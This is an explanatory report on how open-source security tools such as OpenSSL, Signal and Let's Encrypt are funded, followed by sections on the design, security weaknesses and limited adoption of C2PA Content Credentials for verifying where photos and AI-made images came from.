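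Grants suit new tools better than old ones. A funder can say in advance what a new tool will do and when it will be ready, and can announce the launch. Maintenance has no end date, and its success leaves little to announce because it mostly means that nothing goes wrong. If a tool depends on one grant with a 90% chance of renewal each year, the chance of ten renewals in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Upkeep needs a willing funder every year, so Sandberg's point that a single willing funder can get a tool built doesn't extend to it.

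### What Heartbleed exposed

In April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that much of the web used to encrypt connections. The flaw had gone unnoticed for two years. OpenSSL's "heartbeat" feature let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't verify. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the website's private key.

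Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wrote that month in an essay reproduced by Zeus News that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue estimated that this would pay for 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code. OpenSSL's own developers charged $250 an hour, so it would pay for eight hours of their time.

OpenSSL also earned money from contracts, though never more than $1 million a year in total. Marquess told the public radio station KALW (2014) that the contracts paid for work specific to each company. Very few covered reviewing old code or preparing new releases. US Defense Department agencies had spent substantial sums over a decade to get OpenSSL certified to a government standard, which in his view did nothing for the software's overall quality.

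About $100,000 in signed OpenSSL contracts was waiting because no qualified developer was free to do the work. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job, and Marquess had once been shocked to learn that his own consulting income was more than five times Henson's. He thought OpenSSL needed at least six people working full-time.

More money might not have prevented Heartbleed. The programmer who wrote the code had a good record, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed it. The large companies and government agencies that used the code could read it, as could anyone else, and finding the flaw would have made a security researcher's reputation. Another reviewer or two might have missed it too. But with only one full-time developer, a serious mistake was bound to get through eventually. The companies relying on OpenSSL had left that risk to a handful of people who were, in Marquess's words,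 "ignored and unappreciated until something goes wrong".

### What the emergency money achieved

In the week after the news broke, about 200 people gave OpenSSL roughly $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. According to LXer, a Linux news site, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon then each agreed to give $300,000 over three years, for a combined $700,000 a year.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, ran the resulting fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* reports that within a year the fund was paying Henson and another main developer, Andy Polyakov, and had helped the OpenSSL team hold its first meeting in 15 years. The Koch of the title maintained GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP. The foundation found similar problems elsewhere, including in the software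 that keeps the world's computer clocks synchronised, which a couple of people largely maintained.

The fund quickly improved OpenSSL's position, but it was a response to a disaster that had already made the news. ACM Queue called computer security a game "you can win only by losing first". A project whose flaws are still undiscovered may need money just as badly, but has a much harder time raising it.

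OpenSSL has since found steadier income in commercial support contracts. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026), which employs many of the project's developers, reported in February that it had 21 staff and had come close to breaking even in 2025. All its revenue came from these contracts, and 86% of customers renewed. Marquess had recommended them in 2014 because they pay developers to fix problems that they would have to fix anyway. Banks and technology companies buy them because they build products on OpenSSL and need help quickly when something breaks. People who use a free messaging app have no comparable reason to buy support.

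Paying for a replacement can also be better than maintaining old software indefinitely, although the replacement will need maintenance too. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, has invested heavily in Rustls, an alternative to OpenSSL. Rustls is written in Rust, a language designed to rule out errors like the one behind Heartbleed. ISRG (2025) reports that Rustls is already faster than OpenSSL on several measures.

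### What Signal and Let's Encrypt cost

Signal and Let's Encrypt both provide free encryption, but their costs are very different. The table uses their 2024 tax filings, which Siviq and ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group* republish.

| 2024 | Signal | ISRG, including Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $38.0 million | $7.9 million |
| Income | $29.4 million | $9.6 million |
| Largest source of income | Gifts and grants, 74% | Gifts and grants, 97.7% |
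| Users | Not published | About 492 million websites |
| Cost per user | Unknown | About 1.6 cents per website |
| Assets minus debts at year end | −$4.7 million | $5.1 million |

ISRG spends about 1.6 cents per website, but this also covers Rustls and other projects, so Let's Encrypt itself costs less. The cost per website has probably fallen since, because the number of websites grew to 762 million in 2025 and each extra automated certificate costs very little.

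Signal's cost per user is hard to compare with that of other projects because its makers don't collect data about how people use the app (Whittaker and Lund, 2023, *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*). If it had 50 million users, it would have cost about 76 cents per user in 2024.

About half of Signal's spending goes on its staff of around 50. Most of the rest pays for infrastructure, which cost about $14 million a year in late 2023:

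| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Text messages and calls to verify new users' phone numbers | $6 million |
| Servers | $2.9 million |
| Bandwidth | $2.8 million |
| Storage | $1.3 million |
| Other services | $0.7 million |

Signal therefore pays to register each new user before that person has sent a message. Whittaker and Lund say that phone companies have raised the price of verification texts as people stopped sending ordinary ones, and that some companies share the proceeds with fraudsters who generate fake sign-ups. *Signal Will Let You Sign Up Without a Phone Number* (Rudra, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Signal was testing a way to join without a phone number for $3. The charge may help keep out spammers, which is the main purpose of the verification texts.

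Engineering work can also reduce costs. Signal lets people find which of their contacts use the app without showing Signal their address books. This once took nearly 600 servers and cost more than $2 million a year. Improvements to the method and the hardware cut the number of servers to about ten, even though more people were using the feature.

### How secure the income is

Signal spent $8.6 million more than it received in 2024. Gifts fell only slightly, from $22.7 million to $21.8 million, but licensing fees fell from $10.3 million to $6.4 million. Signal still had about $27 million in cash, savings and investments, enough to cover three years of deficits that size. Its costs have also grown more slowly than it expected. Whittaker and Lund had forecast that Signal would need about $50 million a year by 2025.

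Signal also owes $33.8 million on a loan from Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp. The debt grew in 2024 by exactly the year's interest, so Signal appears to have added the interest to the loan instead of paying it. ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation* shows that in 2018, its first year, the foundation owed $105 million and received no gifts. Few new messaging apps have such a generous lender. Acton is also the foundation's only member, so he alone can elect its directors.

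Signal says it aims to live on small donations and avoid depending on any one source. The filing omits donors' names but offers some evidence of progress. American charities must report how much of their support comes from very large private donors. Signal's figures imply that no such donor gave more than about $2.5 million of the $91.6 million it received in gifts in the five years to 2024. The rule excludes money given through other public charities, so the figures may miss some wealthy donors.

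Let's Encrypt is much cheaper to run, but its income is less predictable. ISRG received $8.1 million in gifts and grants in 2022, $5.1 million in 2023 and $9.3 million in 2024. Its spending stayed almost level between 2023 and 2024, because hundreds of millions of websites depended on the certificate service, which had to keep running whatever donors gave. ISRG lost $2.7 million in 2023 and finished the year with net assets of $3.4 million, so another loss that size would have used up most of what was left.

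Smaller services have come closer to shutting down. Session, an encrypted messenger with 1.7 million monthly users, was due to close in July 2026 for lack of money but then secured $200,000, about 12 cents per monthly user, according to TechRadar's *'A critical tool for fighting against an Orwellian future'*. On 1 December 2026, the foundation behind Matrix, an open standard for messaging, was also asking the public for donations. Le Pape (2026), in *Our independence supports your sovereignty*, argues that governments and businesses take a risk when they communicate through systems that someone else controls. If so, they have good reason to help pay for an open alternative, but each can use it without paying.

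### When the funder is a government

Governments can pay for maintenance out of taxes, which avoids everyone waiting for somebody else to give. For years, the United States was a major funder of tools for getting around censorship and surveillance. Much of the money went through the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that Congress funds through the US Agency for Global Media. The fund supported Signal early on, as well as the Tor Project, whose software hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through several volunteers' computers.

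In March 2025, the agency moved to end the fund's grant, and the fund sued. Signal had little direct exposure by then, as it had reported no government grants for 2024. If an agency that provides 80% of a tool's income withdraws, the developers must raise five times as much as before from everyone else to keep the same budget, compared with only a quarter more if the agency provided 20%.

US foreign aid had helped pay for civic projects abroad, but the United States cancelled most of its aid programmes in 2025. Iyer (2024) had warned in *What happened to Civic Tech in Africa?* that projects funded by grants from foundations and foreign governments depended on their funders' changing priorities. Iyer adds that African groups that start charging for their services to become independent can lose access to grants reserved for non-profits.

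Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, uses public money to pay for work on open-source software that other software depends on. It treats such software as infrastructure, so a project can get funding without promising a new product or waiting for a disaster like Heartbleed.

ISRG has announced €1 million from the agency to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers, which could eventually break the encryption now in use. The sum is large for an organisation that spent $7.9 million in 2024, but it pays for one defined improvement, so ISRG still has to find money for routine costs elsewhere. German taxpayers are also funding work that benefits websites everywhere, and a future German government could stop paying. Several public funders would reduce that risk, although each would be tempted to let the others pay.

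### Did closed projects run out of money or users?

OpenSSL and Session show that a tool can have plenty of users and still run short of money. Among civic projects that closed, the opposite seems to have been common. The Civic Tech Field Guide is a public database of tools and organisations, and its collection of closed projects is known as the Civic Tech Graveyard. In 2018, its founders, Stempeck and Sifry (2018), in *Knowledge from failure*, reported that about 50 of roughly 800 tools and companies in the guide had closed or no longer served their original purpose. They gave four common reasons:

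1. **Nobody wanted it.** Several start-ups had ample early funding but couldn't attract users. They included Votizen, Ruck.us and other social networks for voters.
2. **The owner had better uses for its resources.** FixMyStreet's owner, mySociety, closed PledgeBank, for example. Often another organisation was already doing the same job well.
3. **Another company bought it for its staff.** The Huffington Post bought Localocracy, which then shut down.
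4. **Nobody had planned for it to last.** Many civic games stopped working as technology changed around them.

Lack of money isn't on the list, but it plays a part in some of the reasons that are. An owner choosing between projects is deciding where to spend a limited budget, and a game that no longer works needed maintenance that nobody had paid for. The share of closures, about 6%, is also suspiciously low for such a risky field. The guide would omit any project that closed before someone added it, and some listed projects may have stopped working without anyone updating their entries.

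The Graveyard later grew, and Iyer's essay discusses a sample of 70 cases. Iyer writes that most of these projects failed "despite ample funding" because they couldn't keep users engaged, underestimated how hard it is to get people to act together, or lost out to the big social networks. Iyer doesn't say how many failed for each reason, so the sample gives only a general impression of how common each was.

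Iyer lists lack of funding first among the causes of failure for African projects. Pollicy, a Ugandan civic technology group, also says that lack of income causes most start-up failures there, but Iyer founded Pollicy, so the two opinions aren't independent. Still, the difference from the Graveyard is plausible, because an American start-up could raise money from investors or a large foundation before it had any users, while many African groups relied on short donor-funded projects and had to reach people with poor internet access.

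*Why do Civic-Tech Tools Struggle?* (Oseni and Coulibaly, 2026) compared eight projects in Nigeria and Mali using public documents. They included Tracka, which lets Nigerians check whether promised public works are happening, and Urban Alert, which takes complaints about local services by radio. The study found that reliance on donors was a persistent problem, along with unresponsive officials, low trust and poor internet access. Urban Alert uses simple technology but still needs money for airtime and for staff to check the complaints.

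This study can't show how often a lack of money closes a project, because it doesn't describe the eight projects as closed. It also contains no budgets or interviews, and Coulibaly works for the foundation that created one of the projects. Its evidence is more useful for understanding what keeps projects small, including agencies that don't act on residents' reports.

It is hard to tell whether a tool failed for lack of money or lack of users, because each can lead to the other. A funder may drop a tool that few people use, and a team without money can't advertise its tool, fix faults or answer users. The order of events would help to settle individual cases. Low demand is the more likely cause if use had been falling for two years before the last grant ended, while lack of funding is more likely if use was steady or growing until the money stopped, as at Session. Researchers would need monthly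 visit counts and financial accounts from the same projects.

Some closures aren't failures. Volunteers in Washington, DC built ANC Finder to help residents find their neighbourhood representatives. The tool is no longer active, but the city government later adopted the idea in its own system, according to *The Productiveness of Failure in Civic Tech*. ANC Finder would look like a failure in a list of closed projects, but residents kept the service and the volunteers no longer had to maintain it.

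## How signed records of a photo's origin were designed, 2011 to 2026

Around 2011, two non-profits began building camera apps that could help show a picture was real. They were WITNESS, which helps people film human rights abuses, and the Guardian Project, which makes privacy software for phones. They wanted phone makers to take over their idea, as Washington's city government did with the idea behind ANC Finder. Gregory (2026), who worked on the project at WITNESS, recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that people kept dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake.

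### An app for witnesses

The Guardian Project's *CameraV app and the InformaCam System* describes an early system for recording a photo's origin. When first opened, the app generated an encryption key from the pattern of noise in the phone's camera sensor, which differs from camera to camera, so that the key could later help confirm that a picture came from that phone. The app also collected as much metadata as it could, such as the time and place of each picture. The Guardian Project and the International Bar Association planned a secure server to store the files and track who had handled them.

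The app encrypted the metadata because that information could endanger the person filming. WITNESS's *Secure SmartCam* pointed out that details which help a judge verify a video can also help a repressive government find whoever filmed it.

A specialist app helps only people who install it before they need it. Gregory (2014), in *How An Eyewitness Mode Helps Activists (and Others) Be Trusted*, asked whether someone like George Holliday, who filmed police beating Rodney King in Los Angeles in 1991, would have a human rights app. WITNESS therefore wanted ordinary phones and platforms to include an optional "eyewitness" or "proof" mode. Hargrave (2015) made lobbying technology companies for this mode a priority that year. WITNESS and the Guardian Project talked to many of the large companies, including Apple in about 2016, but none of the talks led to a built-in mode, and Gregory writes that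 "we were too early." The two organizations' own app continues as ProofMode.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A phone maker would have paid for the engineering, while most of the benefit would have gone to activists, newsrooms and courts. Generative AI later gave companies a stronger reason to act, because their own customers began to doubt what they saw. But the industry's work on provenance began about three years before AI image generators became popular, so generative AI can't have started it.

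### How two projects became one standard

Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote records of how people made and edited media. In Project Origin, Microsoft worked with the BBC and other news organisations on ways to show that a report came from its publisher. The two efforts came together in 2021 in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a single free standard. Records made under the standard are called Content Credentials.

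By July 2026, C2PA's steering committee included Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and the BBC, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Between them, these members made cameras, editing software and AI image generators, ran social networks, and published news. Several parties had to act in turn, so it was sensible to bring them together where each could see what the others were planning. WITNESS also joined the work and helped assess how the standard might harm people.

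### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a protest and a newspaper publishes it. If everyone involved uses Content Credentials, it works like this:

1. **Capture.** The camera computes the picture's hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one.
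2. **Statements.** The camera writes "assertions" about the picture, such as the camera's model, the time, and the fact that a sensor captured a real scene. It can add the location.
3. **Signature.** The camera combines the hashes of the picture and the statements into a "claim" and signs it with a private key. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key, much as one does for a website.
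4. **Edit.** An editor crops the picture and blurs a bystander's face. The old hash no longer matches, so the editing program keeps the camera's record and adds a second, with a new hash and a list of the changes, and signs that too.
5. **Publication.** The newspaper can add its name in a further statement, which it signs with its own certificate. IPTC maintains a list of verified news publishers.
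6. **Check.** A reader's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the latest record, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted certificates.

If all these checks succeed, the reader knows that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since the last signature, provided that the signer's key is secure. The checks don't show whether the caption is accurate or whether somebody staged the scene. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) similarly treats a valid signature as evidence of who signed a statement, not of whether the statement is true.

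### Where the record gets lost

Signed records can stay with footage from camera to viewer when the makers of cameras, editing software and video players cooperate. At an industry event, Adobe showed its Premiere editing software preserving the records from a Sony camcorder's footage, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap*. An engineer from WDR, a German public broadcaster, presented a video player that displays such records.

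The record is easily lost unless every system that handles the photo is set up to keep it. A screenshot creates a new file without it. A newspaper's publishing system may make smaller copies of a photo for phones, and each copy needs its own signature because its hash is different. Social networks routinely remove metadata from uploads. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" symbol on pictures that arrive with valid records, but it strips the record from the copy it displays, so readers can't check that copy with another tool.

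C2PA accepted this weakness deliberately. Its security guidance states that the standard does not protect against someone removing the whole record. IPTC argues that forcing records to stay attached could harm compatibility and users' control over their files. WITNESS had itself asked platforms for ways to strip metadata, because the location stored in a photograph can lead someone to the photographer's home.

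The intended remedy is to put a second, less fragile link to the signed record in the picture itself. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a three-part method that Collomosse and Parsons proposed. An invisible watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the pixels, carries an identification number that software uses to find a stored copy of the signed record. The software then compares the picture's fingerprint, a list of numbers summarising what the picture looks like, with the fingerprint in the record. A fingerprint changes little when someone compresses or slightly crops the picture. If the two are close enough, the record probably belongs to the picture.

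Comparing fingerprints is necessary because someone could copy a watermark from a real photograph onto a fake one. The watermark also makes the fingerprint check more reliable by pointing to a single record. If the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures match once in a million comparisons, searching a billion stored fingerprints would give about 1,000 false matches, whereas checking only that record would give a false match once in a million times.

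*Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) finds that AI editing can erase even watermarks designed to survive ordinary changes. Companies generally keep their watermarking methods secret, because anyone who knows the method can more easily remove the mark. Checking software therefore has to query each company's service to find out whether a picture contains that company's mark. Adobe has published a method called TrustMark, but it can only guard against accidental loss.

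### Which combinations are reliable

In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, examined how these methods perform together. Its researchers listed 60 combinations of results a checker could get from a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service had created and signed the file and all three methods were in use.

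Only 20 of the 60 combinations gave high confidence, and all 20 depended on one of two routes:

| Route | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| The record is still attached | A valid signature from a trusted signer, and a hash that matches the file |
| The record is missing | A watermark leading to a stored record whose hash matches the file |

Some combinations are far more common than others, so these 20 don't imply that a third of files would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable result until more people adopt the standard.

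The second route still requires an exact hash match, so it works if a platform removes the record but leaves the picture's data unchanged. If the platform also compresses the picture, or a reader takes a screenshot, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash won't match and the result is no longer high-confidence. Watermarks can therefore recover many lost records, but usually without the certainty that made signatures attractive.

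Microsoft's researchers advise showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker ones to specialists, partly because of what they call a reversal attack. Someone could take a genuine photograph of a massacre, use an AI tool to change a patch of sky, and post the result. A "modified with AI" label would be accurate, but it would help the attacker dismiss the whole picture. A better display would mark the altered area and show a small copy of the original. If the edit had blurred a face to protect someone, though, that copy could expose them. An editor can remove sensitive images from the record, but IPTC says many tools don't yet support this well.

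The advice is also poorly suited to the people WITNESS had in mind. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't produce high-confidence records, because its owner may be able to tamper with the software that signs them. Secure hardware inside the camera would help, but until cameras with it are cheap, a person filming abuses during an internet shutdown is likely to have weaker proof than a company generating pictures in its own data centre.

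### Should a missing record count against a photograph?

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that if anyone can remove a record, the system deters cheating only if people become suspicious of files without one. IPTC hopes they eventually will. How reasonable that suspicion is depends on how widely signed records are adopted.

In a collection of 1,000 photographs, suppose 100 are fakes without records. If 10% of the genuine photographs carry records, 810 don't, so fakes make up 11% of the photographs without records, barely more than their 10% share of the whole collection. If 90% of the genuine photographs carry records, only 90 don't, and the share of fakes rises to 53%. Signed records are therefore a public good that needs a critical mass, because each signed photograph makes a missing record slightly more informative.

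The 90 people with genuine but unsigned photographs would face more suspicion than before. Some would own older phones, and others would have removed the record to stay safe. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* identified a related risk that marginalised communities and small news outlets could lose out if they lack the tools or can't use them consistently because of privacy concerns.

### What the security analysis found

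*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) was the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. The team, which included a researcher at America's National Security Agency, studied the specifications, the certification programme and the software that checks records. They also used formal methods, building a mathematical model of the messages exchanged and searching it for ways to deceive one of the parties.

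One weakness is that someone can replace a signed photo's timestamp, and the checking software will show the new date without a warning. This is possible because the timestamp comes from a separate service, which confirms that the camera's signature existed by a certain time, and nothing in the camera's signed data refers to that confirmation. If the service issues only accurate timestamps, the new date can only be later than the original, but that is enough to make a photo of an old war look recent.

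Some parts of a file have no protection. The standard lets a camera exclude certain data from the hash so that people can remove it later without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location for this reason. The researchers changed the location in one of its photographs, and ProofMode's checking tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. In October 2026, Buchanan showed in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* that excluded data could also undermine a record's date. His example was a picture of winning lottery numbers with a valid timestamp from hours before the draw.

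The standard also made it optional to check whether an authority had cancelled a certificate. In 2025, Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI image, and Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate that November. More than six months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been cancelled. Signed records can also expire. A signed image from a pilot by Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. This can be a problem for election officials because American law requires them to keep election records for 22 months.

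IPTC replied to such concerns in July 2026 that the standard uses the same kind of cryptography as internet banking and that recent versions have fixed earlier problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. The claim about cryptography is true but doesn't answer the criticism, since Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the cryptography is sound and object to how the standard combines its parts. The claim about fixes is partly right, since version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Requiring a timestamp also doesn't prevent someone from replacing it.

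Even a perfect specification would work only if the devices that sign photos were secure. In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with a valid signature from Google's Pixel camera app (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). The app held the highest security rating in C2PA's programme.

These attacks take some skill and a motive, so the records can still work well for routine purposes where nobody wants to cheat, such as an AI company labelling its own pictures. They are much weaker evidence when someone has a strong motive to forge them, as in court cases or wars. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on them for journalism or legal evidence yet.

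### How a record can expose a photographer

WITNESS's earlier concern about metadata also applied to the new standard. In July 2026, WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which describes seven ways the technology could expose people. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one of them at length. In it, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name during setup. By default, the program adds her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. When she sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, the file includes her name.

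The standard doesn't require any of this. Its designers meant people to opt in, and they kept a person's identity separate from the basic record. But a software company can reverse that choice with one default setting. A government could do so by law without any change to the standard, for instance by requiring journalists to register before their work can carry valid records. The seven cases are scenarios, so they show what the technology permits but not how often it happens. WITNESS still supports provenance and wants rules to accompany it.

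Leaving out the name isn't always enough. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that if a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, anyone can see that the pictures share a source. Identifying the photographer of one then identifies the photographer of all. Paquin, who also worked on Microsoft's report, compares several remedies:

| Remedy | Can viewers link the pictures? | Can the certificate's issuer trace them? | Works with the current standard? |
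|---|---|---|---|
| A self-made certificate, reused | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for each picture, as on the Pixel 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures that can't be linked to one another | No | No | No |
| A mathematical proof that a trusted certificate exists, without revealing it | No | No | Partly; today's checkers can't read it |

IPTC quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz as saying, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." The conflict may be less absolute, because the last two remedies could show that a camera from some trusted group took a picture without revealing which camera, although the picture's viewpoint might still identify the photographer. Paquin has built working prototypes of both remedies, but neither is ready for a reporter to use.

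For now, IPTC recommends that publishers remove all earlier records before publication and add a new one under their own name. This protects the source, but it also removes the camera's signature, so readers have to trust the publisher about where the picture came from. An unknown activist can't rely on that trust the way a well-known newspaper may be able to.

### What the design protected and what it cost

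Several choices that slowed adoption had reasonable purposes:

| Design choice | What it was meant to protect | How it made adoption harder |
|---|---|---|
| People opt in | Those who don't want a record | Most files have none, so a missing record means little |
| Anyone can remove the record | Users' control and compatibility with other software | Platforms can discard what camera makers paid to add |
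| The hash must match exactly | Readers, from undetected changes | Every program that resizes a picture must sign it again |
| Only approved products can join the trusted list | Readers, from self-appointed signers | Toolmakers must go through certification |
| Identity has a separate signature | Creators who want to stay anonymous | Publishers that want to be named need another certificate |

The certificate a publisher needs to sign its name costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC, and fitting the system into a newsroom usually costs more. Website owners faced similar obstacles before Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic. No service has done the same for small publishers, and one would be harder to build, because a computer can check who controls a website more easily than who counts as a news organisation.

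C2PA could fix two weaknesses in its standard without giving up the privacy it wanted. The designers made checking whether a certificate has been cancelled optional because the permitted method involves asking the issuer about that particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that downloading a full list of cancelled certificates would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids it. They also propose extra signatures that would let people remove a photo's location without letting anyone insert a false one.

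Whether to make the records removable is a harder choice. Removability probably slowed adoption the most, because a camera maker gains little from signing pictures if the platforms where most people see them discard the signatures. Platforms could preserve records by default and still let users delete them. Most records would then stay attached, and the filmmaker could remove her name if she knew it was there.

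## How far Content Credentials are used and who requires them, 2024 to 2026

Many well-known companies say they support Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members and cites new products such as Google's Pixel 10 phone and a Sony video camera. But few images on news sites carry the credentials. In July 2026, the press standards body IPTC checked 6,845 images from news sites and found Content Credentials on 15 of them (0.22%), including four on IPTC's own website.

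The two figures don't contradict each other, because an organisation can join the initiative without ever signing a picture.

### How IPTC counted

The count comes from Metawatch, a program that IPTC runs every month. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the program covers a hand-picked list of major news publishers around the world and downloads only the lead image from up to 20 of each publisher's most recent articles. It then checks each image file for a signed record and for ordinary metadata, such as the photographer's name.

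This method measures what reaches readers. A single download can't show whether a photograph without a record never had one, or whether the publisher or the network that delivers its images removed the record.

Ordinary metadata gives a rough idea of how much the removal of signatures matters. In September 2026, 10.7% of the sampled images carried embedded metadata of any kind. If cameras had signed every picture and the signatures had survived as often as other metadata, Metawatch should have found signatures on about one image in ten. In July it found them on about one in 450. Signed records may be more fragile, since every resized copy needs a new signature, but most of these photographs were probably never signed.

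The few signatures also had little to do with photojournalism. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists six from OpenAI, four from IPTC, three from Adobe and two from the design company Canva, but none from a camera maker. Two of the 15 failed the check, one because the image had changed after signing and the other because the signing certificate had expired.

IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) gives a higher share for November, 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 images. Some of the rise may come from changes in which publishers and articles the program sampled. IPTC (2026) again found four signed images on its own site, and this time all four failed the check.

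Metawatch covers only photographs, so it misses the signed video that some broadcasters now produce routinely. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to IPTC. IPTC (2026) also reports that, at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2026, a Japanese broadcaster said it had used the standard in regular production for a year, and Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism. A broadcaster can sign a finished bulletin and show the record on its own website without waiting for camera makers or social networks.

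### Whether social networks label AI-made posts

Labelling AI images should be easier than tracing news photographs, because a few large companies make many of the popular image generators and have promised to mark what they produce. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has twice tested whether the labels appear.

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

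For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms:

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. TikTok's improvement is clear even though the mix of tools had changed, because it now labelled files from other companies' tools, all of which it had missed in October.

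Deliberate fakes are probably labelled less often than the content in either audit, because anyone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output.

IPTC traced many of the failures to a mismatch between the marks that AI companies add and the marks that platforms read:

| AI tool | Mark in the file | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content Credentials | Labelled all | Labelled all | Apparently doesn't read this mark |
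| Google | Content Credentials, in a more complex form | Labelled all | Missed them | Apparently doesn't read this mark |
| Meta AI | A field in ordinary photo metadata | Missed them | Labelled them | Labelled some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest could each read the marks from two of the three companies, so both scored 67%. IPTC recommends that every AI company add both kinds of mark. IPTC has an interest in this because it maintains the metadata field that Meta uses, but the advice is sensible and easy to follow. Following it would probably have brought LinkedIn close to 100% in this test, and Pinterest would also have caught Google's images.

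Some of the failures therefore came from the tools. Meta AI didn't add Content Credentials, although Meta had joined the standard's steering committee in September 2024 (C2PA, 2024). Others came from the platforms. Instagram labelled fewer than half of the pictures made with its parent company's tool, assuming that a third of the images on Instagram came from Meta AI. Indicator found that labelling also depended on the device used for uploading. Probably one reason is that some apps convert a file before sending it, which can destroy its provenance record.

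### Three billion labels on TikTok

In May 2024, TikTok became the first social media company to promise to label AI content automatically using Content Credentials, according to Fortune (2024). C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated by July 2026. ChannelX (2026) describes them all as videos.

That number is compatible with TikTok's poor result in the audit. If people had posted 9 billion AI-made videos, TikTok could have labelled 3 billion and still missed two-thirds of them. TikTok hasn't said how many it missed, so its total doesn't show how reliable the labels are.

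The total also includes labels that creators added themselves and labels based on invisible watermarks. Indicator ran a narrower test of whether TikTok recognised files from three outside companies. It is unclear how many of the 3 billion labels depended on Content Credentials.

### Why most companies wait

Leica and Nikon started adding support for Content Credentials to their cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. But PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* found that many camera makers were holding back a full rollout until news publishers used the records, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support them. PetaPixel had spent two weeks testing a browser extension that displays Content Credentials and found it mostly useless because almost no photographs online had any.

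Publishers have some reason to adopt Content Credentials early. Project Reynir (2025), a Norwegian effort to get newsrooms to sign their work, cites a BBC experiment in which provenance information increased trust among people who didn't use the BBC. The information did not lower trust overall, and a medium amount of detail worked as well as a lot. A little-known outlet might therefore gain more than a famous one, though it is also less likely to have money for certificates and new software. The added trust can also be misplaced, since a signed photograph can have a false caption.

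Keeping metadata attached also requires ongoing attention from a publisher's technical staff. Metawatch found credit information on 95% of USA Today's lead images in September 2026, while an earlier study had found none in 2019. But across Metawatch's first four runs, nine publishers started carrying metadata and 18 stopped.

Platforms have less reason to show Content Credentials than to read them. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can use the data to sort or filter posts. A visible label mainly benefits viewers, and the platform has to design it and deal with mistakes. The image forensics researcher Hany Farid concluded from the first audit that disclosure wasn't the platforms' highest priority.

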